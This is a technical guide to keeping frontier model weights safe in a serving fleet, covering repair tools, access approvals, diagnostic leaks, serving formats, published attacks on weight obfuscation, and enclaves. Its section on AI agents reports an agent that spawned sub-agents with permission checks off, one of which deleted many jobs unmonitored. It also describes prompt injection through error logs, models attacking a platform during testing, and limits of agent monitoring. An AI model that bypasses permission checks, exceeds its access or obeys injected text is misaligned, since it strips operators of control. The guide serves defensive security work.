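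In the example fleet, the repair tool should offer five actions: drain a pair of hosts (stop sending it requests), restart the pair, return it to an approved version, replace a host, and collect a fixed set of diagnostic readings. The engineer chooses an action and a host from menus and can't enter a file path, script or command.

### Asking for more access

Some jobs need more access than the short list allows. For these, engineers usually request just-in-time access, a short-lived permission for one task. An on-call engineer signs in with a hardware key, names the host and the action, and links the request to an open incident. The access system checks that the engineer is on shift and that the incident is real, then grants permission for that host only and removes it when the time is up.

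Multi-party authorisation adds a step before the grant. A further person sees the exact action and either approves or refuses it. For break-glass access, someone outside the shift does the review afterwards. In the example fleet, the rules might look like this:

| What the engineer wants to do | Who approves | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, restart or replace one pair, or return it to an approved version | Nobody, if the tool's automatic checks pass | One action |
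| The same for more than 20 pairs in an hour | Another engineer on shift | 30 minutes |
| Collect extra readings from one host, from the tool's fixed list | Another engineer on shift | 1 hour |
| Open a shell on a test host that holds random numbers instead of weights | Another engineer on shift | 8 hours |
| Open a shell on a host that holds real weights (break-glass) | Another of the four named engineers below, and the security officer on duty | 1 hour, after which the tool wipes the host |

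Only four senior platform engineers can request the last kind. They belong in Tier 0. Together with the 14 release engineers and key administrators, they make 18 people, within the limit of 20 whom RAND would allow to make copies.

Anthropic uses some of the same controls. According to its February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. RAND is stricter even at SL2, where it calls for a hardware key for every sensitive action, or for any action taken more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last sign-in. An hour is long enough for a theft, since a host sending data at 10 gigabits a second can send its whole 1 TB shard in about 13 minutes if nothing limits the connection.

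Time-limited access also does little to stop someone who is entitled to request it. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders", whom its safeguards do not aim to stop, as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. An engineer moved from standing to just-in-time access is therefore still someone the safeguards do not aim to stop. The change gives the company a record and an approver, and makes a stolen password harder to exploit, but a dishonest engineer can wait for a real incident and request access then. Removing the ability to request access from 146 of the 150 people on the rota does more to reduce this risk.

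### Corrupted output at 3 a.m.

At 03:00 an alarm reports that one pair of hosts in the example fleet is answering users with nonsense. An accelerator may be miscalculating, some of the weights may have changed in memory, or a new software version may have a bug. By 03:04 the on-call engineer has drained the pair, which doesn't require a shell, and users stop seeing the nonsense.

An engineer opens a shell on both hosts, since either could be at fault, and compares the loaded weights with the files on disk. By 03:30 the engineer has traced the fault to one accelerator. After a reset and some tests, the pair goes back into service at 03:41.

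An engineer with access only to the repair tool requests from each host a hash of the shard in its accelerators' memory and the result of a fixed calculation with a known answer. A wrong hash means the weights are damaged, while a wrong answer with a correct hash points to a faulty chip. At 03:08 one host fails the calculation, and the engineer replaces it with a spare. The spare downloads its 1 TB shard in a little over five minutes at 25 gigabits a second, then loads and tests it, and the pair is back in service at 03:20.

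| | Shell login | Replacement through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop seeing bad output | 03:04 | 03:04 |
| Pair back in service | 03:41 | 03:20 |
| Engineer knows the exact cause | 03:30 | Next working day |
| Weights a person could read | 2 TB, the whole model | None |
| New copies of the weights | Anything the engineer saved | One shard, which the register shows |

These times are invented, and using a shell might be faster if the fault were simple or the spares had run out. The difference hardly matters for a single pair. If the pair sat idle for ten hours until the day shift arrived, the lost service would equal 18 seconds of downtime for the whole fleet.

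The hashing tool should hash only whole shards. If it returned the hash of any range an engineer chose, it would leak the weights. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an engineer could request the hash of one weight, compare it with the hashes of all 256 values, and learn the weight.

Replacing a host doesn't fix a bad software release, because the new host runs the same software. The filtered logs should be enough to show a pattern of failures. They contain software versions, error codes, temperatures, timings and test results, but no memory contents or user text. If many pairs running the same version fail, the engineer rolls them back to the last version that worked. To find the bug, a developer can use a shell on a test host that has random numbers in place of the weights.

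Some faults appear only with the real weights. With the usual approval, a developer could copy the weights to an isolated room and investigate there, which RAND allows for up to 50 people. Arranging this would take days, so a company that chooses this route accepts slower fixes for some bugs.

### Retiring a host

When a faulty host leaves the fleet, it still has a shard on its disk and, until it is switched off, another in its accelerators' memory. The KMS deletes the host's key, the repair tool switches the host off through its baseboard controller, and one shard is removed from the register. A technician gets permission to open the rack only after these steps.

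Deleting the encryption key clears a disk better than overwriting it. Solid-state disks keep spare areas that ordinary overwriting doesn't reach, and nobody can overwrite a disk that has stopped responding. If one in 20 of the fleet's 8,760 yearly failures is a dead disk, 438 disks a year leave the racks with a shard on them. Those shards are unreadable as long as the host kept its key in memory and never wrote it to the same disk.

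The deletion also has to be final. Many companies back up their KMS, so a deleted key may survive in last week's backup. SL5 is the only level at which RAND asks for an irrecoverable key policy, meaning there is no other way to get a key back. A company could adopt this policy for host keys at any level, because a host that loses its key only needs a five-minute download from release storage. This reasoning doesn't apply to the keys to release storage itself.

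Memory keeps its contents briefly after the power is cut. RAND cites 2008 Princeton research that recovered encryption keys from memory chips after a computer lost power. Cooling the chips gives an attacker more time. Accelerator memory is harder to attack this way because the manufacturer seals it into the same package as the processor. Even so, waiting a few minutes before opening the case is an easy precaution.

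Faulty accelerators usually go back to the manufacturer under warranty, but a cautious company might pay to destroy them instead. Under RAND's SL3 rule that no outside service may have access to the weights, the company also can't let a supplier's support staff run a remote session on a live host or examine a crash file.

### Diagnostic files that contain weights

Engineers use crash files, profilers and memory snapshots to see what was in a machine's memory when something went wrong. On a serving host, weights take up most of that memory. Crash files can include weights from main memory, and some accelerator tools can also save the accelerator's memory. Profilers mostly record timings, but many can also record the numbers a program is working on. A snapshot taken so a running machine can resume later has to contain everything, including the weights.

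Many companies automatically collect crash files in one store that any developer can open. Such a store would turn a Tier 0 secret into a Tier 2 file without anyone intending it. If one in 100 of the example fleet's failures left a full memory file, the store would gain about 88 a year, and a thief needs only two, one from each half of the model.

The remedy is to disable full memory dumps on serving hosts and instead write a short report containing only permitted fields. Short reports can also leak weights. If each host's daily report included one megabyte of memory, from a different place on each host, the reports would add up to the whole 2 TB model in 500 days.

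A company can test whether weights are getting into its files by loading a recognisable pattern of numbers onto a spare host, crashing the host in every way the engineers can think of, and searching all the company's log stores for the pattern. Between tests, it can check the size of the largest diagnostic file from each host every day. A permitted report should take up kilobytes, so a 100-megabyte file needs an explanation.

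### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who by default had to approve each command and file change. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to a blog post by the company Unless, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of the prompts and that human review caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic announced these figures alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

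Those people were approving one prompt after another from their own coding assistant. An engineer who gets one request a night to open a host that holds weights should do better, though the rate may still be below 100 per cent. Asking for fewer approvals would help. If each of the example fleet's hourly repairs needed a colleague's consent, the engineers on the rota would approve 8,760 requests a year and soon stop reading them. Under the rules in the table above, ordinary repairs don't need approval.

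Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in its coding agent, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, thinks this is better than constantly asking users for confirmation. But he points out that it would still have missed 11 per cent of cases. That is much better than human review, but still too many misses for a system that guards weights, where one dangerous command may be enough to expose them.

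A security team can test whether approvers read requests by sending them fake ones they should refuse, such as a request for a shell on a host with no open incident, and counting how many they approve. A typical approval time of four seconds also suggests that approvers aren't reading the requests.

The same team should check that no one has added a free-text field to a tool. Engineers add them because they keep running into jobs that the predefined actions don't cover, and a single "extra options" box handles all of those jobs. Each night, an automatic test can try a forbidden command and a forbidden file path on every action in the repair tool. The team can publish the number of actions that accept free text, with a target of zero.

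### AI agents as operators

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic reasons that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the potential damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and gain more access.

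An incident at Anthropic shows how wide access can go wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the extra agents, so it found out from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. If an agent had copied files instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert the company.

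Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still covers only part of what agents do. By rud.is's account, it examines 25 per cent of the impactful actions taken through common coding agents but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and researchers read about 50 cases a week by hand. In tests that Anthropic reported in February, the monitoring flagged 91 per cent of 187 staged attacks. But it reviews actions only after they happen, as would the surveillance that the company plans for insiders.

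Hard limits are therefore a better main defence for a repair agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and ability to run programs, rather than relying on permission prompts or the model's good behaviour alone. Anthropic also describes failures that came through the access those limits allowed, which led it to revise its designs. In the example fleet, the repair tool provides that access, and it should offer the agent the same short menu as a service engineer.

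Agents add a danger that human operators mostly don't face. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If a user's message crashes a host and ends up in the error log, a repair agent that reads the log might find an instruction to collect a memory file and send it somewhere. Keeping users' text out of the logs protects the agent as well as users' privacy. An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

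The company can check in two ways whether a repair agent has too much freedom. It can compare the permissions the agent's credential grants with those the agent used in the past month, and remove the unused ones. It can also measure the share of agent sessions with a complete log, including sessions that one agent starts for another. If that share is below 100 per cent, an incident like Anthropic's could happen again.

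### Emergencies and the reliability objection

Operations engineers have good reason to fear that these controls will make outages longer. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's network failed to deliver traffic properly for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December, 28 per cent of the applications behind it went down for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare says that both outages took too long to fix and that its own security systems made matters worse by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Some internal systems also depended on others that had gone down.

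A two-hour-and-ten-minute outage of the whole example fleet would lose as much service as nearly nine months of hourly host failures lasting 41 minutes each. So the objection is a serious one for faults that hit many hosts at once.

However, configuration changes caused both outages, not access controls, and Cloudflare doesn't say how many minutes the access problems added. Tight control of changes can also prevent outages. Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka say Google applied a set of criteria to a sample of its outage reports and extrapolated to the rest, and that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the scheme. The estimate is a judgement about what might have happened, made by people who favour the project, and the other 87 per cent of outages would have been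 unaffected. Even so, it suggests that restricting engineers doesn't have to make a service less reliable.

Only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, and those routes reached few tools. The company concluded that it needed to make them more widely available. It responded by building backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, rather than granting standing access, and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026, according to its report on the completed work.

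Cloudflare's staff needed to see what was happening and to change production, and in a serving fleet neither requires reading the weights. A company can give all 150 people on the rota an emergency route, which works even when the approval service is down, to drain hosts, restart them and return them to an older version. The emergency route to a shell on a live host can stay with four people, since each extra person with emergency access is another account to steal.

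Google's fallback would need changing for this purpose. When the approval service fails, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest that an engineer act alone and give a reason, which would probably alert the security staff. That is tolerable for a restart. When the proxy fails, they suggest temporarily adding engineers to the groups with direct access to production. In a serving fleet, that would restore the access the proxy had removed. A second copy of the repair tool, at another site and with its own sign-in system, costs more but avoids the problem.

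Restarting hosts to fix a KMS failure makes the outage worse, so these failures need their own rule. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a central safety check that can stop people from rebooting much of a fleet at once. In the example fleet, this check would refuse restarts whenever the KMS is unreachable. At SL5, RAND strongly prioritises security over availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault.

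Emergency access can also become a habit. It is working well when people use it only for drills. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest measuring how often engineers use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, and how many people are in production groups, but they give no Google figures for either. In the example fleet, the first measure is the share of break-glass sessions with no declared incident, and the security chief could read the list of those sessions every month.

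### Testing with an insider's account

The measures above catch failures the company has anticipated. To find others, RAND's SL3 requires an outside team to attack the system using employee credentials. It also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

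In the example fleet, the company could load ten spare hosts with marked random numbers and give testers two weeks to get any of those numbers out of Tier 0. The testers would start with a service engineer's account, as the last section suggested, and then try a platform engineer's. After that, they could work without an account but write text into tickets and user requests, to see whether they can steer the repair agent. The company would then repeat the exercise with its outbound limits switched off, to test the repair tool alone, and again with the limits back on and the testers given a shell on one host, to test the limits alone.

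The testers should record how long detection took and whether the first warning came from an alarm or a colleague. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out, others had seen worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest.

Companies rarely publish the results of such tests, and RAND gives none. Anthropic's August risk report describes a related exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to rud.is. The exercise tested whether monitors notice a misbehaving agent, not whether someone with an on-call engineer's password could reach the weights.

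A real attack may begin at an employee's home. RAND traces the breach at the password manager LastPass to media software on an employee's personal computer, where the attacker exploited a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A company should know what testers could reach by the next morning if they compromised a service engineer's home computer in the same way.

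## Serving formats and what a thief could do with them

If an attacker copies everything on a serving host, the company's loss depends partly on the format in which the host held the model. The thief may want to run the model, train it further or learn how the company built it, and each of these requires different material. Companies choose serving formats mainly to save money. Most formats do little to stop someone who already controls a host, though people often credit them with protecting the weights.

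### What a thief needs for each purpose

A thief who wants to run the model rarely has to infer its architecture from the weights, because a serving host also keeps a configuration file listing the layers and their sizes, a table for turning text into tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and software tuned to the model. The thief also needs suitable hardware, but it doesn't cost much. RAND put the cost of the computing in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens.

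A thief could train the model further in two ways. Fine-tuning the finished model to strip out its safety training takes only the weights and a modest amount of new data. Resuming the company's own training run to produce a stronger model requires the weights plus the original training data and code and, ideally, the optimiser state.

The optimiser state is the largest part of the example company's checkpoint, but it is worth less to a thief than its size suggests. With common settings, its running averages mostly reflect the last few thousand training steps. A thief without them can start new averages from zero, train at a reduced learning rate for a few thousand steps, and then continue as normal. This takes some computing time and may make the model worse for a while, but replacing the data and code would take far longer.

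Earlier checkpoints are a more serious loss. Companies usually do most of their safety training late, so a checkpoint from before that stage may answer requests that the released model refuses. A series of checkpoints also shows how the model changed during training, which helps a rival work out what the company did, especially alongside the experiment logs. The final weights reveal much less about the training process. They do reveal the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to secure than the weights anyway, since many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

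The conversion job offers some protection by leaving out information. Someone who copies the served model can run it immediately and fine-tune it, but learns fairly little about how the company made it.

### Fewer bits per weight

Weights rounded to 8 bits are almost as useful to a thief as the originals and take half as long to copy. The thief can also round them further. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because 4-bit models still perform decently. At 4 bits, the example model shrinks to 1 TB and would run on one of the fleet's hosts instead of two.

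*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much further a thief could compress a model than the company serving it. The company has to keep its compressed model fast to run, while a thief only has to copy it out of the company's systems and can repair the damage later by training it on public text.

Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair by further training, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The original scored 56.5 per cent. Random weights that went through the same repair scored 25.6 per cent, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number the developer used to train the original model.

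Brown and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe this as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on the exam at about 1.5 bits, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training.

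Their headline figure of 100-fold compression is weaker still. It rests on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals numerically, without full tests of whether the models still worked. Applied to the example model, the results look like this:

| Bits per weight | Size of the whole model | Evidence that the model still works |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | The form it had in training |
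| 8 | 2 TB | The fleet serves it |
| 4 | 1 TB | Common practice; RAND's planning assumption |
| 1.15 | About 290 GB | One small model, after repair |
| 0.1 | 25 GB | Numerical closeness only, for one model with 70 billion weights |

The example model has over a thousand times as many weights as the small Qwen. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, which would make theft easier, but nobody has confirmed this by running a compressed frontier model. A company could reasonably plan for 1 TB as the likely size of a theft and a few hundred gigabytes as a possible one. RAND's 2024 recommendation, which includes a safety margin, is similar: treat the weights as at most a tenth of their size in memory, or 200 GB here.

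A thief may also need only part of the model. RAND's warning about a quarter of the weights applies to mixture-of-experts models, where most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts and the model uses only a few experts for each token. In the example fleet, a quarter is 500 GB as served, or 250 GB at 4 bits. RAND gives the warning as a possibility and cites no test of it. It doubts that 1 per cent of the weights is worth much to anyone, though it expects that view may change.

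These sizes matter most for theft over a network, where a limit on outgoing data that looks strict for 2 TB could be ten times too loose. They matter less for an insider who can walk out with a disk, since one ordinary disk can hold the uncompressed model. Brown and colleagues leave such insiders out of their analysis.

Fine-tuning a model so that its weights had fewer regular patterns made it harder to compress. The compressed size grew by 3 to 10 per cent, though the results were rather noisy. At best, the 290 GB compressed copy would grow to about 320 GB, which is hardly worth an extra round of training on a frontier model.

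### Copies split across hosts

Splitting each copy across a pair of hosts protects the model if a single machine or disk is stolen, but the protection disappears quickly as more hosts are stolen. If every copy has the same split, the chance that randomly chosen hosts hold both halves between them rises from about 50 per cent with two hosts to 94 per cent with five and 99.8 per cent with ten. Malicious software that spreads through the fleet will collect both halves without having to target particular hosts.

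The value of half a copy to a thief depends on how the company splits the model between hosts. If one host holds the first half of the layers and its partner holds the rest, neither half can answer a question, because the calculation stops in the middle. If each host instead holds all the shared layers plus half of the experts, it has something closer to a complete but thinner model, which is the case RAND's warning covers. Engineers usually choose the split for speed, but the security team should have a say when the model is a mixture of experts.

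The split becomes much more useful if the company's access rules stop any one person from opening both halves. In the example fleet, four senior platform engineers can request a shell on a live host. The access system could record which half each engineer has opened and refuse them the other while the model is in service. A thief would then need two people's accounts. The rule would cause almost no inconvenience because these requests should be rare, although it could become awkward if all four engineers have opened the same half.

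### Formats tied to one chip

A compiler can turn a model into a program for one kind of chip, rearranging the weights to suit that chip's memory. The result looks meaningless to someone expecting an ordinary model file, which slows a thief down.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns such programs back into ordinary models. It uses a language model to help read the compiled code, then inspects the program's memory as it runs. The tool recovered the models from 88 programs almost exactly. Eight other programs used quantised weights, as the example fleet does, and the top answer from their recovered models was correct 72 per cent of the time on average. These were small models for phones and similar devices, so the figures don't carry over directly to a data centre.

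A thief may not need to undo the compilation, because the compiled model will run on any chip of the same kind, and many companies sell or rent the common ones. If the fleet uses a chip that only its owner can get, the thief has to convert the weights first, which takes significant work but only delays their use. On most language-model hosts, the weights are also stored in a separate file from the compiled code, and their order can be worked out from the serving software.

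In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of locks meant to tie a model to its chip. Soft locks use extra training to make a model slow or inaccurate at any level of precision except the one its owner intends. Removing one takes about as much work as fine-tuning the model. Hard locks scramble the stored weights with a key that comes from the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to do a long sum.

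The clock-cycle key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Different graphics cards built around the same chip model gave the same key, so it doesn't stop a thief who buys one of those cards. A stronger lock uses a pattern unique to one chip, and Clifford and colleagues rate it infeasible to undo without that chip.

According to the paper, none of the locks provides security on its own, and the paper excludes attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware. An operator on a serving host has access that is just as useful, because they control an authorised machine that unlocks the weights every time it runs. A hardware lock could protect the weights on a stolen disk or in a copy taken from release storage, but the example fleet already encrypts both.

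### A smaller model in place of the large one

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. If the company serves the small model and keeps the large one off the fleet, a thief on a serving host can't get the large one. This is the only format discussed here that puts the valuable weights out of the operators' reach, so it reduces all three losses. It is also the one customers notice, because the small model is usually worse.

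Suppose the example company distils its model into one with 200 billion weights, which take up 200 GB at 8 bits each. The small model fits on a single host, so every host now holds a complete copy. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in under three minutes. The small model is less valuable than the original but easier to steal, so replacing the original may leave the company worse off if the small model is still capable enough to be dangerous.

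RAND left distillation and pruning (deleting the less important weights) out of its security benchmarks because it found little evidence that they work as protection, though it said they might still turn out to be useful. It also worries that limits on outgoing data will stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Using both models makes more sense. If the small one can answer nine requests in ten, the company might need the large one on only 400 hosts instead of 4,000. A thief could still steal the large model from two hosts, but would have far fewer hosts to target. If the whole fleet has one failure an hour, one of the 400 would fail about every ten hours. A small team could reasonably escort a technician to each of those repairs, but not to one every hour.

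### CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is software that scrambles the positions of weights in memory without changing their values. It is meant for companies that rent their machines. In its threat model, the host's software is trustworthy, but an attacker may be listening on the PCIe bus or reading accelerator memory from a neighbouring machine. This attacker sees raw bytes without the serving software's record of which bytes belong to which layer, but can normally work that out because the software stores the layers in order, in long unbroken stretches. CloakLM removes this order in three tiers.

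The bottom tier fills the bus with meaningless traffic, which competes with a thief reading through the bus. Copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds. Loading the model also slows down by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which could add about 18 minutes for a 1 TB shard. The overnight replacement in the previous section, which had the pair back in service at 03:20, would then finish at about 03:38. The slowdown helps, but a thief could still copy a 1 TB shard in about three hours.

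The middle tier loads the layers in a random order, so someone watching the bus can't tell which layer is passing. Jain and colleagues tested it against a simulation of an earlier attack because they didn't have the hardware to tap a real bus. Without the defence, the attack rebuilt a small yes-or-no classifier perfectly. The defence cut the rebuilt classifier's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

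The top tier breaks up the layers. CloakLM scatters each layer's 2 MB memory pages across the accelerator's memory and moves them again from time to time. Jain and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the address ranges they measured sat on unbroken stretches of memory before scattering, and less than 3 per cent did afterwards. They also copied the memory and tried different orderings of the pieces, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. This attack rebuilt 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours but failed on a 64 MB model protected by CloakLM.

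Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator and didn't slow answers in between, so the top tier adds little overhead. Its strength is less clear. The 32 pages of a 64 MB model can go in about 10<sup>35</sup> different orders, so trial and error unsurprisingly failed. But every page still contains 2 MB of real, readable weights. A cleverer thief could look for pages whose numbers fit together, and Jain and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt. They aim to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible.

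The CloakLM paper says the system doesn't protect against someone who controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines) or the firmware. Such a person can look up where every page went. In the example fleet, the people with this control include anyone with administrator rights and anyone who takes over the baseboard controllers. CloakLM may be worth having in a rented building, where strangers handle the cables, but it doesn't justify relaxing the rules for the company's own engineers.

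### Rotating the weights

A company could regularly change a model's weights to try to stop a thief from assembling the model out of small pieces. The answers can stay the same because many different sets of weights perform the same calculation. Brown and colleagues tested a version in which the server regularly applies a random rotation to part of the model, so pieces copied on different days shouldn't fit together.

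Rotation didn't hold up as a defence, because a thief who knows about it can convert each stolen piece back to a standard form. In a test on one layer, recovering usable weights took only tens of training steps, although relearning every layer at once proved much harder. Brown and colleagues also tried mixing noise into the weights. This made the conversion almost 50 per cent less accurate but lowered the model's exam score by 6 per cent, and they expect that a capable attacker could filter the noise out. Rotation might slow a patient outsider a little, but it wouldn't hinder an operator who copies both halves in one night.

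### Weights scrambled for an untrusted accelerator

More ambitious schemes scramble the weight values themselves. Researchers designed them mainly for phones and other devices that customers own. The device has a small enclave, which its owner shouldn't be able to look into, and a fast accelerator, which the owner can read freely. The enclave gives the accelerator scrambled weights, the accelerator does the heavy multiplication, and the enclave corrects the result.

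The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication. Adding a completely random number to every weight would hide the model well, but removing its effect would take the enclave as much work as doing the whole calculation itself. Designers therefore use simpler disguises, which reveal some information about the original weights.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

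(W + S + L) D Π

Here W is the table of real weights for one layer. S alters a few scattered entries, L adds a simple repeating pattern, D multiplies each column by its own secret number, and Π shuffles the columns. Each column can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling and rescaling don't change any arrow's direction, and S alters too few entries to move the arrows much. L can push them in only a few directions, so their components in all other directions stay visible.

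Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, produced close working copies of models protected by several schemes that disguise the weights. It assumes that the attacker fully controls the device, sees the same weights under several different disguises, and has the public model the owner started from. The researchers also propose a stronger disguise, against which Collapse did no better than an attacker who could only send the model questions. They tested this disguise only against the original form of Collapse and don't claim that it is secure in general.

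The survey *SoK* (2026), which covers AI on mobile devices, includes a scheme called NNSplitter that hides only 0.002 per cent of a model's weights in an enclave. Without them, the model's accuracy falls to 10 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' terms this is S on its own, so a thief could still read nearly all the real weights and might be able to repair the model quite easily.

Another scheme, ArrowCloak, was designed to hide the directions of the arrows. Its designers had broken five earlier schemes in 2025 by comparing those directions. They argued that undoing ArrowCloak would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this argument was backwards. The designers had rewritten their scheme to look like Learning with Errors, but they needed to show that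 anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem.

Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak in practice. It bends all the arrows using one shared direction, and an attacker who has the whole table can find that direction and remove it. The attack needed no queries to the model and no training data. It recovered at least 99.92 per cent of the hidden order, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs. Using 512 shared directions instead of 64 cut the agreement on one model from about 96 to 48 per cent, but the attack still recovered almost all of the hidden order. More directions also mean more work for the enclave.

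Both attacks need the public starting model. This gives some protection to a frontier company, which normally trains from scratch, but less if it has published the weights of a closely related model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on one design that does not need the starting model. To save time, this design's enclave prepares a small fixed set of random masks and mixes them afresh for each request. Every mixture stays within the limited range of the original set, so an attacker who watches enough requests can work out that range and then the secret order of the weights.

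One attack recovered the secrets of a single layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights. Using fresh masks for every request would stop it, but would bring back the overhead the design was meant to avoid.

Data centres can mostly avoid relying on scrambling schemes. Newer server accelerators have their own enclaves, so the company doesn't need to hand scrambled weights to a chip it can't trust. The schemes matter mainly on hardware without enclaves, where their record since 2025 is poor.

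### When a separate format is worth having

The table takes the thief to be someone with administrator rights on both hosts of a pair, unless it says otherwise.

| Format | Running the model | Training it further | Learning how the company built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only, without training state | No protection | Small delay | Real protection |
| 8 or 4 bits per weight | No protection | Hardly any | None |
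| Split across two hosts | Protects if the thief reaches only one | Same | Hardly any |
| Compiled for one chip | Delay, longer if the chip is rare | Delay | Small delay |
| Distilled model only | Thief gets the weaker model | Thief starts from the weaker model | Some protection |
| CloakLM | None; useful against outsiders reading the hardware | Same | Same |

A separate serving format is worth having when it keeps something off the fleet. The optimiser state and earlier checkpoints are easy to leave out because serving never needs them. The company should check that the conversion job drops them, along with any training logs and notes stored in the same folder. Distillation is worth the loss in quality when it means most hosts no longer hold the large model.

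Each additional format also makes the weights harder to protect, because it adds a conversion job that handles readable weights, a set of files in release storage and an approval. A company that serves the same model at two levels of precision on three kinds of chip may have six versions to track, and a thief needs only the least protected one.

Marking the weights is a format change that can help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record where and when someone had loaded the model. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the whole message after further fine-tuning. They didn't test a thief who tries to remove the mark, and compressing the weights to about one bit each might well damage it. If each host in the example fleet marked its own shard, a leaked copy could point to the two hosts it came from, and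 so to the people who had opened those hosts. The repair tool would then need a separate expected hash for every host, because no two shards would be identical.

Changing only the number of bits per weight should not change any access rule. If the example company moved from 8 bits to 4 to save money, each host could hold the whole model in the same 1 TB. The fleet would have twice as many copies, and a thief would need one host instead of two.

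## How an enclave keeps weights from the people who run the host

An enclave is a part of a machine whose memory the hardware blocks everything outside it from accessing, including the operating system and administrators. It is meant to stop someone with administrator rights on a serving host from getting the weights, which none of the serving formats does. Confidential inference means running a model inside an enclave.

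*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, gives the fullest public design. The design aims to hide users' prompts and answers from the companies that run the service, and to hide the weights from whoever runs the machines. A system can do either without the other, so a product sold as confidential inference may not protect the weights.

### From encrypted file to first answer

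In the example fleet, the sequence that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would go like this:

1. The conversion job encrypts each shard with a data key. The KMS encrypts that data key with a master key, which never leaves the KMS. The company stores the encrypted shard and the encrypted data key together.
2. Ordinary software on the host, called the loader, starts the enclave and copies the encrypted files into it. Operators control the loader. The enclave's only connection to the outside is a channel that runs through it.
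3. The hardware computes a hash of the software in the enclave. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash and the public key.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer and that the hash is on its list of approved software. If so, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
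6. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so only the enclave can recover the data key. It decrypts the shard inside protected memory and loads the model.
7. Users' text goes in and the model's output comes out. The enclave's program has no function for sending out anything else.

The accelerators have to pass a similar check. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each of the company's chips has a private signing key fused into it at the factory. A checking service compares signed reports from the accelerator and the processor with known good values once, at start-up, before anyone releases a key.

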